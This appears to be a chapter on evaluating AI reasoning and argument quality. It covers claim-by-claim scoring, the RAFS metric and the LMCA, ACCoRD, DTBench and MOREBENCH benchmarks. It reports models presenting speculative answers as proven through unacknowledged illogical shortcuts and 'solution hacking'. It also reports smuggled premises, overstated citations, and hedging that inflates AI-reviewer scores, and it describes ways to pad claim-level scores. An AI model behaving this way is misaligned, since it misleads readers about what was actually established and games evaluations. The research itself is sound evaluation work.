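| "The result holds", with the lemma presented as known | Unknown | No | Yes |

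Where an answer key exists, evaluators should score whether a conclusion is true as well as how well it is supported. Someone who relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis may fairly object that it was false despite the good reasons for believing it. But evaluators should keep the two scores separate, because otherwise a lucky guess and a sound derivation would get the same mark.

### What labelled speculation is for

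A rule that deducted points for every conclusion that might be false would discourage authors from offering conjectures. For example, if a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one earns, a model scores best by withholding any idea it is less than 75% sure of. But suppose an idea has a one-in-ten chance of being right, a test costs $400, and a correct idea is worth $10,000. Testing it gains $600 on average, so a lab would want to hear about it. If the model presents the idea as established, however, the lab may skip the test and build on an idea that is probably wrong.

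Complexity theorists have proved many results on the condition that the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, and they have stated that condition. If the hypothesis is refuted, readers will be able to tell which results have lost their support.

Developers can prompt models to state which parts of an argument they haven't proved. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level mathematics problems, uses a prompt that calls for a bold and complete attempt, even if it turns out to be wrong. The model must not present an unproven step as a standard result, and its last line must list what it proved and what it assumed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training a model for olympiad problems, uses a more cautious prompt. A model that can't finish a proof should give the strongest rigorous partial proof and name the exact claim that remains unresolved.

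The bold prompt should produce more ideas to test, but the cautious one is safer for a reader who wants to use the result. The bold prompt forbids the model from concluding that a problem is open, so anyone who copies the final answer without the last line will present a guess as a finding.

### Scoring support claim by claim

To score support, a judge splits a text into separate claims, checks each step, asks whether the conclusion follows from the steps, and compares the author's stated confidence with the confidence that the reasons warrant. Take this invented argument:

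*Trout numbers in the river fell by 40% between 2015 and 2025. A factory that releases warm water opened upstream in 2016. Trout do badly in warm water. The factory therefore caused the decline, and closing it would bring the trout back.*

A judge might score it like this, with probabilities that are rough estimates:

| Claim | Support | Stated | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout fell by 40% | Yearly counts | 0.95 | 0.95 |
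| The factory opened in 2016 and releases warm water | Public permit | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trout do badly in warm water | Well-known biology | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The factory caused the decline | The timing fits, but there are no temperature readings and nothing about fishing or drought | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Closing it would bring the trout back | Depends on the previous claim, and on the river recovering | 0.95 | 0.3 |

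The 0.3 comes from multiplying 0.5 by an assumed 60% chance that the trout would return if the factory was to blame. The facts are fine, but the last two claims overshoot their support by 0.45 and 0.65. The author could remove the first gap by writing that the factory may well have caused the decline, and that temperature readings above and below it would be a good test. Whether the cause turns out to be the factory or drought, the original should lose points and the revised version should not.

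Checking steps is harder when an author presents a doubtful step as common knowledge. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* calls this "premise smuggling" and reports an audit of eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range model. The audit could not confirm that any citation was made up, but all eight proofs relied on an important claim with no proof or source. An automatic check searched for phrases such as "well known" and "standard argument", then had a model judge the sentences it found. All five sentences that the judge confirmed were real cases, but they came from only four of the proofs. In the other four, Gemini had mostly applied a real theorem where its conditions didn't hold, without any phrase that signaled the problem.

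Eight proofs are too few to show how common this is. *QED* (2026) also reports that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by two stronger models, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5, had errors, such as citing a source that did not contain the claim.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, compare stated with warranted strength in long reports that AI systems write from many sources. Their method extracts a report's main conclusions with any qualifications attached. One model then searches the cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. After grouping the evidence by topic, a judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The table gives results for the largest of their four sets of questions, with 404 to 445 conclusions per system:

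| System | Scored 3 or more (material) | Scored 4 or more (severe) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited but still had one of the lowest scores, so this score may depend more on careful wording than on careful reading.

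Judges often disagree about what counts as overclaiming. For *K-Bench* (2026), three judges assessed 1,602 runs of AI agents on real scientific requests. At least one judge reported overclaiming in 54% of the runs, but all three did so in only 13%. The overclaiming rate an evaluator publishes can therefore depend heavily on how many judges have to agree.

Checking claims separately from writing them can help catch overstatements. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) found that models often overstated how fully a cited paper answered a research question. When the models later checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of 34 such claims.

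### The Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score

The Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score (RAFS), which Shukla and colleagues propose for mathematical problems, has four components, each between 0 and 1.

*Step validity* measures whether each step of the reasoning follows from the problem and the steps before it. A verifier, such as another model, estimates the probability that each step does. The step validity score is a weighted average of the geometric mean of these probabilities and the lowest of them. Including the lowest gives more weight to a single bad step, which the geometric mean can dilute in a long solution. If nine steps get 0.99 and one gets 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.73, but averaging it equally with the lowest value gives 0.39.

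*Answer support* measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The verifier estimates the probability that the complete reasoning implies the answer. The system also changes one important step, for example by increasing a calculated number, and has a model read the answer from the edited text. If the answer doesn't change in the expected direction, it may not have depended on that step. The component is a weighted average of the two results, and RAFS gives no score if fewer than two edits pass quality checks.

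*Answer consensus* measures how much the model's answers agree when it solves the problem another 16 times. It is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they are evenly split among the alternatives. *Reasoning stability* is high if the solutions that reached the most common answer make much the same claims in the same order.

RAFS is 100 times the weighted geometric mean of the four components. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. This is how it compares with an ordinary average when three components are 0.9:

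| Fourth component | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.68 | almost 0 |

The last value is not exactly zero because the formula adds a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With an arithmetic mean, a solution with no valid reasoning could still score 68 out of 100. The geometric mean makes every component necessary, so agreement among samples can't make up for invalid reasoning.

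Shukla and colleagues give the example of someone who buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. A model miscalculates 55 − 40 as 10, adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" and gives the profit as $15. The answer is right, and 16 further attempts might well agree on it, but low step validity would lower the score.

The paper proposes a method and reports no confirmatory results. Shukla and colleagues plan to test the method on 2,400 solutions that mathematically qualified people will label, and estimate that it will use 12 to 25 times as much text as simply answering the question. Nobody yet knows whether it finds more silent failures than checks that use less text.

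RAFS also looks poorly suited to speculative work. If a model makes the same mistake every time, consensus and stability will both be high. Stability also falls when two valid proofs of the same result differ. As defined, consensus measures only how much the 16 samples agree with one another, not whether they agree with the answer under review.

### Speculative answers presented as proofs

The Putnam solution comes from a study of what Arcuschin and colleagues call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, where a model uses clearly illogical reasoning to make a speculative answer look proven and never acknowledges it. They gave six models 215 Putnam problems with answers that are hard to guess. A model judge then answered eight questions about individual steps in the correct solutions, including whether a step made an obviously invalid deduction. The researchers reviewed every flagged solution by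 hand. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Correct answers | With an illogical shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (a thinking model) | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |

The paper gives shortcut rates of 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ 32B, but it seems to have swapped the two models' totals of correct answers. Qwen 72B had ten shortcuts among 41 correct answers, or 24%, and QwQ 32B had one among 115, or about 1%.

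It is unclear whether the models could detect the flaws in their own reasoning. In a separate chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its own faulty solutions, but it also reported such a step in 40 of its 56 other correct solutions. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that some shortcuts may be honest mistakes. An evaluator can judge whether the reasoning supports the conclusion without settling this, because the argument fails either way.

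The version published in 2026 repeats the analysis with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge flagged 35% of the correct solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote without extended thinking and 23% of those it wrote with extended thinking. These rates appear to be from before any manual review, so they aren't comparable with the table, but the thinking models again did better.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from eleven models, most of them newer. They had a panel of model judges look for "solution hacking", where a model reaches the right answer by an invalid shortcut such as guessing a formula. The panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of each model's correct answers, with GPT-5.5 at 21%. When wrong answers were included, the panel flagged 2%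 of solutions to easy problems, 28% of solutions to competition problems and 37% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam.

Ren and colleagues call their hack rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions in a set of 300 expert-labelled solutions. But false alarms outnumber misses when fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacks. If 20% were hacks, a panel with these error rates would flag about 26%. The 17% may be too high for ordinary solutions, since they deliberately included many suspicious ones in the 300. Even so, most of the published rates could be too high or too low.

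Solution hacking also differs from lack of support. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size, tried the primes nearby and found six with the right product. They count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory, but multiplying the primes proves the answer, so the conclusion is fully supported. A teacher might still want to deduct points, but someone who only needs the primes has no reason to object.

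They also tried telling models not to use shortcuts and letting them reply that they could not solve the problem rigorously. On hard problems, hacks fell from 22% to 7% of solutions under the strictest version, and abstentions rose from 0 to 23%. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of hacks fell by only 3.4 points. More than half of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, though the models also produced fewer sound solutions.

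### Hedging everything

A model can avoid overclaiming by never committing to anything. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. A model judge counted qualifications with no basis in the original paragraph, such as a doubt about a confounding factor that the authors never mentioned. In paragraphs analysing results, the originals had 0.04 of these qualifications per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5's revisions had 0.08 and GPT-6 Astra's had 1.30.

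GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. Two PhD students compared a sample of its changes with the full papers. The retractions mostly corrected real overstatements, but most of the qualifications it added gave a careful reader no new information. When the models were asked only to polish the text, they added almost no qualifications.

Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and that the scores fell when they removed only the qualifications. In a small study, human readers found the same revisions harder to read. Training a model on an AI reviewer's scores could therefore teach it to hedge more without making its conclusions better supported.

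Hedges are also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only about a quarter of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time.

One remedy is to limit the number of hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), on training models to describe images, allows one to three ambiguous phrases in a typical caption and reduces the reward increasingly steeply beyond that. This is easy to automate, but a count doesn't distinguish needless hedges from necessary ones, and an honest account of weak evidence may need many. Hedges are also awkward to recognise because a word like "may" can express doubt or permission, as *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out.

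A better remedy is to deduct points for understatement as well as overstatement. In the trout argument, the evidence supported about 0.5 confidence that the factory caused the decline. If the author writes that it "might conceivably" have caused it, which suggests about 0.1, the gap is 0.4, almost as large as the original gap of 0.45. The judge could also ask the author to name the evidence behind each qualification, since "further factors may be relevant" would fit any argument, while readers can learn what to measure from "there are no temperature readings".

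### Splitting one large claim into many safe ones

Claim-by-claim scoring has another loophole if the score is the share of claims with good support. Three of the five claims in the trout argument pass, for a score of 60%. Adding 15 trivial facts, such as that trout are fish, raises the score to 90% (18 of 20) without strengthening the support for the conclusion. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating that Biden is human, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. An evaluator can also weight claims by how much the conclusion depends on them, or score the conclusion separately.

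Removing trivial claims doesn't help when every claim is informative and the text misleads only as a whole. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a biography that mixes facts about two men named Dick Hanley, one from American football and one from swimming. The biography describes a person who never existed, but an automatic fact-checker scores it 100% because each fact is true of one of the two men.

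An author could do something similar in the trout example by stating the three facts and leaving out the last two claims. Every remaining claim would have good support, but most readers would still conclude that the factory killed the fish. To catch this, a judge has to write down the conclusion a reader would draw from the whole text and score that too.

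## Rating arguments when conclusions cannot be checked

After writing down the conclusion a reader would draw from a text, a judge still has to decide how well the text supports it. Evaluators could check a verdict on the trout argument by measuring the river, but they have no such test for an argument about utilitarianism, so they need another way to tell good judges of such arguments from bad ones. Cooper and colleagues compare a judge's ratings of arguments with those of experts, without deciding whether the conclusions are true.

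### Why arguments might be easier to assess

The approach assumes that people can assess arguments about conceptual questions more easily than they can assess the conclusions, particularly when they see an argument in context and rate its qualities separately. It also assumes that assessing the arguments helps people decide whether the conclusions are correct.

Supporters and critics of utilitarianism can agree on whether the objection about infinite value is relevant, and also on how it compares with an objection based on the trolley problem. The trolley objection relies on many people's judgment that it is wrong to kill one person in certain ways, even to save five. Both sides could accept that this objection is more central, because it challenges the idea that only consequences matter. They could also accept that the infinity objection is easier to make rigorous, because the trolley objection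 will always depend on intuition.

Cooper and colleagues also point out that few big debates in philosophy have ended, while opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is fairly weak support, because two philosophers can agree that an argument against free will is important and still disagree completely about whether it works, which is what a judge has to rate.

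### The LMCA dataset

The LMCA dataset (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) contains *positions*, which are texts that make or argue for a claim, and *critiques*, which are attempts to refute them. In September 2025 it had 442 positions and 951 critiques, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. The rest came from philosophy coursework, other datasets, language models and the researchers' own writing.

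Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated many, had their best model judges rate them all, and picked some that the judges disagreed on. They also picked some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not the judges were right.

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the expert estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
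| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader who makes an effort can tell what it means |
| Dead weight | What share of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from strength × centrality and adjusting for insight, clarity and errors |

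The rubric defines some of these numbers exactly. Suppose a position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. A critique of X alone has a centrality of one third, because without X, Z would still be 50% likely, which is a third less than 75%.

A critique's scores for correctness and strength can differ. If it makes only true but irrelevant remarks, it gets full marks for correctness but refutes nothing. A critique with one decisive objection and many false claims loses marks for correctness but not for strength. Appeals to authority add no strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets zero for strength as a reply to an argument for dualism, the view that the mind is not purely physical.

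An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique. At the $800 a day assumed earlier for First Proof's referees, ten minutes costs about $17, while refereeing one First Proof solution costs roughly $1,230. But the referees established whether a proof was right, whereas a rating is an expert's opinion of how good an argument is.

The researchers therefore revisited many ratings. When experts rated the same critique very differently, they discussed it, and anyone who had overlooked something could add a revised rating and explain the change. The dataset keeps both the original and revised ratings. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique, also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This corrected some mistakes, but only where a model disagreed with her, so it may slightly exaggerate how well models do.

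By August 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues, the dataset had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, with 2,140 ratings in all.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. The argument is roughly that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises are meant to count as factual, because the first is about what somebody believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

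According to one short critique, the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. She could be wrong, so nothing follows from this premise alone about what he ought to do. According to a better critique in the dataset, the hidden "ought" is in the other premise. If all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave this critique overall scores between 0.95 and 1.

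This is how the same three experts and Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's leading models of 2025, rated the mistaken critique:

| Dimension | Experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0, 0, 0.2 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

Opus 4 noticed that the premise describes a belief, but still said that its content brings in an "ought". It then praised the critique for exposing the trick. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding examples of rated critiques to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

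The two sides agreed exactly on four of the seven dimensions. A model can correctly rate a critique as clear, concise and aimed at the right target without being able to assess whether it works. Averaging the seven differences equally would give more than half the weight to the four easy dimensions.

### Two ways to score a judge

Cooper and colleagues used two measures of how far a model's ratings are from an expert's. Lower is better for both.

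The *weighted pairwise ranking error* compares pairs of critiques of the same position, using only their overall ratings. If the expert rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that puts them in the same order gets a loss of 0, one that reverses them gets 0.02, and one that rates them equally gets 0.01. The metric averages these losses over the pairs for each position, then over all positions. Reversing two critiques with close expert ratings therefore adds little to the error, which is reasonable because a small difference may just be noise.

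The drawback is that a model can rank critiques correctly and still rate a bad one far too high. Emery Cooper gave the mistaken Aunt Dahlia critique 0 and the better one 1. Opus 4 gave the mistaken one 0.9. A model that gave the mistaken one 0.9 and the better one 0.95 would not be penalized on the pair.

The *custom weighted loss* uses the ratings themselves. Writing Δ for the difference between the expert's value and the model's, ignoring its sign, the loss on one critique is

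0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(strength × centrality) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue).

Opus 4 lost 0.73 in total on the mistaken critique when scored against Emery Cooper's ratings: 0.45 for the overall rating, 0.18 for strength × centrality and 0.1 for correctness. It lost 0.24 on average over the dataset. If the expert rates a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only the clarity and overall ratings count, with equal weight, because nobody can reliably rate the strength of an argument they can't understand.

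The formula multiplies strength and centrality because raters often can't separate them. Suppose a critique shows that a voting system fails an unimportant test and concludes that the system is bad. One rater may call this a weak attack on the main claim, and another may call it a successful attack on a minor one. Four experts rated a real critique of approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but the products of strength and centrality ranged only from about 0.21 to 0.34.

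### How far the experts agree

To test the ratings, four experts rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two more rated some of them. They worked alone at first, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a rating because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

On the custom loss, the experts' initial ratings differed from the average final rating by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. The experts' final figures slightly understate the difference, because each expert's rating is part of the average. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. Rechecking helped even without discussion. Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.12, and her rechecked ratings by 0.08.

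In one case, the raters closely agreed on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. We would expect this if arguments are easier to assess than conclusions, but it is only one case. A direct test would have the same experts also estimate how likely each conclusion is to be right, then check whether they disagree more about the conclusions than about the arguments.

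Three large disagreements survived the meetings. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make anybody less free, since only active interference by others can do that. The critique was that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four experts rated the critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall because they disagreed about how compelling this comparison was. When an argument is mainly an appeal to intuition, rating it isn't much easier than rating its conclusion.

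Differences in interpretation caused more problems than differences in intuition, which supports the claim that context helps. For example, one position is that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique is that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, and the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find that principle plausible, but philosophers have raised well-known objections to it. An expert who takes those objections into account will rate the critique lower than one who doesn't. Discussing the objections in the position itself would remove this ambiguity.

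Raters found that rating strength and centrality separately helped them do the rating and understand one another's ratings, but the separate ratings were too unreliable to use in scoring models.

### From ratings to conclusions

The other assumption, that rating arguments helps people reach conclusions, has less support. Cooper and colleagues defend it by observing that people typically construct and weigh arguments when they form views about philosophy. That shows that people find arguments useful, but not that better ratings would lead them to better conclusions.

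One difficulty is combining the ratings. Under the rubric, a critique with a strength × centrality of 0.1 should reduce a full believer's confidence in the position from 1 to 0.9. Ten such critiques would reduce it to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if they were independent, but only to 0.9 if they all made the same point in different words. Ratings of individual critiques don't distinguish these cases. They also don't account for objections that nobody has thought of. A model that matched the experts on every critique would be useful to someone thinking about utilitarianism, but it might still draw the wrong conclusion about it.

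### How the models of 2025 did

Cooper and colleagues tested about 40 models with a simple prompt. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Ranking error | Custom loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.143 | 0.318 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | not given |

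Random ratings get about half of the comparisons wrong, so reversing every pair would give a ranking error of about 0.35. GPT-5's ranking error of 0.080 therefore means it got about 23% of the comparisons wrong, weighted by importance. Most of these ranking errors have a margin of about ±0.02, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

Newer and larger models generally did better. They might not have, since training a model to please users could make it too generous to weak arguments, and safety training could make it reluctant to question accepted ideas.

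The choice of measure affects how some models compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered critiques clearly better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, but their custom losses were the same. The custom loss is high for a model that is consistently too generous or too harsh, even if it can tell better critiques from worse ones. On squared error in the overall rating, only a few leading models did better than simply giving every critique the dataset's average of a little over 0.3.

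Extended thinking, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, barely helped. In ten comparisons between a thinking and a non-thinking version of a model, thinking reduced the ranking error in six, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was about 0.001. For Claude Sonnet 4, thinking raised the error from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. These models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

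The dataset can also measure how well a model argues. One model writes a new critique of a position that already has three rated critiques, and a second model rates the new critique after seeing the rubric and those three examples. Cooper and colleagues say these ratings are fairly accurate.

### Consistency between related answers

An evaluator can test a model's consistency without an answer key or expert ratings by asking it several related questions and checking whether the answers could all be right together. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), from Cooper and colleagues, does this for probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions. Researchers have tested this kind of logical consistency for longer on factual knowledge, and *LogiConBench* (2026) lists several earlier benchmarks built from commonsense facts and databases.

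Suppose A is the claim that some moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, and B is the claim that people can discover them. One copy of a model gives A a probability of 0.4, and another copy gives "A and B" a probability of 0.5. "A and B" can't be more likely than A, because A is true whenever both claims are true. We can therefore tell that at least one of the probabilities must be wrong without taking a view on moral facts.

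If the model bet at those odds, it would lose at least $10 whether or not A and B are true. It would pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if both are true, and accept $40 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, leaving it $10 down at the start. If both claims are true, the two tickets cancel out. If A is true and B is false, the model loses another $100. If A is false, neither ticket pays.

ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types. Models generated them and an automated process checked them. The researchers also checked and approved 567 by hand, and the main score uses only those.

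A model can satisfy a constraint by luck. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 satisfy the constraint about A and B half the time, so a model that satisfies it 80% of the time is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect consistency. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) applied a correction of this form to the word predictions of pretrained models. They found that larger models satisfied some constraints less often than smaller ones.

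Passing the test doesn't show that the answers are any good. Suppose the best available arguments support numbers close to those of the first model in this table. The last two columns should add up to the one for A:

| Model | A | A and B | A and not B | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.01 | No |

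The second model passes although all its numbers are far off. The third gives the same answers except that its number for A is right, and it fails. A developer who trained the third model for consistency might get the first model or the second, because the test scores those two equally.

A violation can occur without confused reasoning. Separate copies of a model answer the questions, and if the same question sometimes gets 0.4 and sometimes 0.5, small violations will occur by chance. Large or frequent violations are still good evidence against relying on the model's answers to those questions.

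### When a model disagrees with its own work

Other consistency tests compare a model's output with its own later check of that output. Many automated systems rely on a model to review its own work, and the review is hard to make sense of if the model interprets the task differently the second time. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests ten models on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

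These scores come from small samples and have standard errors of about 0.15. When a model fails, it may have answered a good question wrongly, or it may have written a faulty question, in which one of the old options was still right, and answered it correctly. Agreement was higher on simpler tests, averaging 0.89 when models had to give a valid example of a concept and later judge it.

*PotARCin* (2026) uses puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from examples of changing grids. The model writes the rule as a program, so an evaluator can run the program and compare its output with the model's other answers. On one set of puzzles, the program Claude 4.6 Opus wrote agreed with the model's classifications of candidate grids 88% of the time and with the grids the model drew 75% of the time. On another set, the figures were 67% and 55%. Agreement is easier on classification because it is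 a yes-or-no decision. If the program is wrong, a mismatch doesn't show that the model failed to follow the rule it inferred.

*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) proposes having a model compare several of its own solutions in pairs. If the model prefers solution A to B, B to C, and C to A, its preferences can't reliably show which solution is best.

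Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared consistency with reliability, using a collection of medical cases in which doctors had confirmed that models made mistakes. More consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in benchmark performance. One possible explanation is that a model with a stable but wrong concept of a disease will apply it both when it gives advice and when it reviews that advice. A comparison of only ten models can't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason not to choose a medical model on consistency alone.

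### DTBench and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

DTBench tests decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and includes both conceptual questions and questions with checkable answers. It focuses on situations where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. In the classic case, Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

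Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. If you take only the closed box, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If you take both boxes, you can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. This arithmetic has a right answer, but whether it is a good reason to leave the $1,000 behind is a conceptual question, because the $1,000,000 is already in the closed box or it isn't. Epoch AI, a research group, says that DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Only the 407 count towards the score.

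The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three tests. LMCA counts for 60%, and ACCoRD and DTBench for 20% each. A score of 0 corresponds to guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings are noisy. If that judge scored 100 on the other two tests, its index score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91, which is the highest realistic score.

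For the index, LMCA no longer uses either of the 2025 measures. According to Epoch AI, the score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ignores whether a model's ratings are consistently too high or too low, which solves one problem with the custom loss. But a model could therefore rate every critique 0.3 too high, and many bad arguments as decent, without losing a point.

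As of 10 August 2026, the top LMCA score was 73.6 ± 2.1, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, about 17 points below the estimated ceiling. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 with no sign of levelling off, so newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 may well score higher. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start to saturate about a year later.

A single index doesn't show which parts models can still improve on. Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, where guessing would get 40%, so that part of the index can barely distinguish the best models any more. A model with perfect consistency and decision theory that rated arguments at random would score 40 on the index. Anyone who wants to use a model to assess arguments should look at its LMCA score separately.

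### Rubrics for moral dilemmas

LMCA uses the same rubric for every critique, while *MOREBENCH* (2025) uses a different one for each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each list. A criterion might be that the response mentions a particular person's interests or explains how it weighs two considerations against each other. Each criterion has a weight between +3 (critically important) and −3 (critically harmful).

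A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one should score 100, and one that meets every negative criterion and no positive one should score 0. In a simple example with criteria weighted +3, +2, +1 and −3, a response that meets the +3 and +1 criteria, misses the +2 and avoids the −3 gets 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 of 9 points, or 78%.

The researchers tested whether these lists favour one side of a dilemma. For each of 30 cases, experts wrote good reasoning for one choice, and other experts did the same for the opposite choice. The two sets of reasoning averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reasoning that was deliberately made worse scored lower. These results are better evidence that people can assess moral reasoning without first agreeing on the answer than the single LMCA critique is, although 30 cases are too few to rule out a bias of several points.

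The criteria also make grading cheap, because a model only has to decide whether a response meets each one. On a sample of hand-labelled criteria, GPT-5 scored 77.5 on a measure of accuracy and cost $156 to run. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 76.3 and cost $1.91, so the researchers used it.

The researchers graded the reasoning that 14 models from 2025 wrote before their final answers. The models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for integrating and weighing moral considerations. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, which don't match the averages of its results for individual models.) The models' scores on these criteria were almost uncorrelated with their results in mathematics, coding or general expert knowledge.

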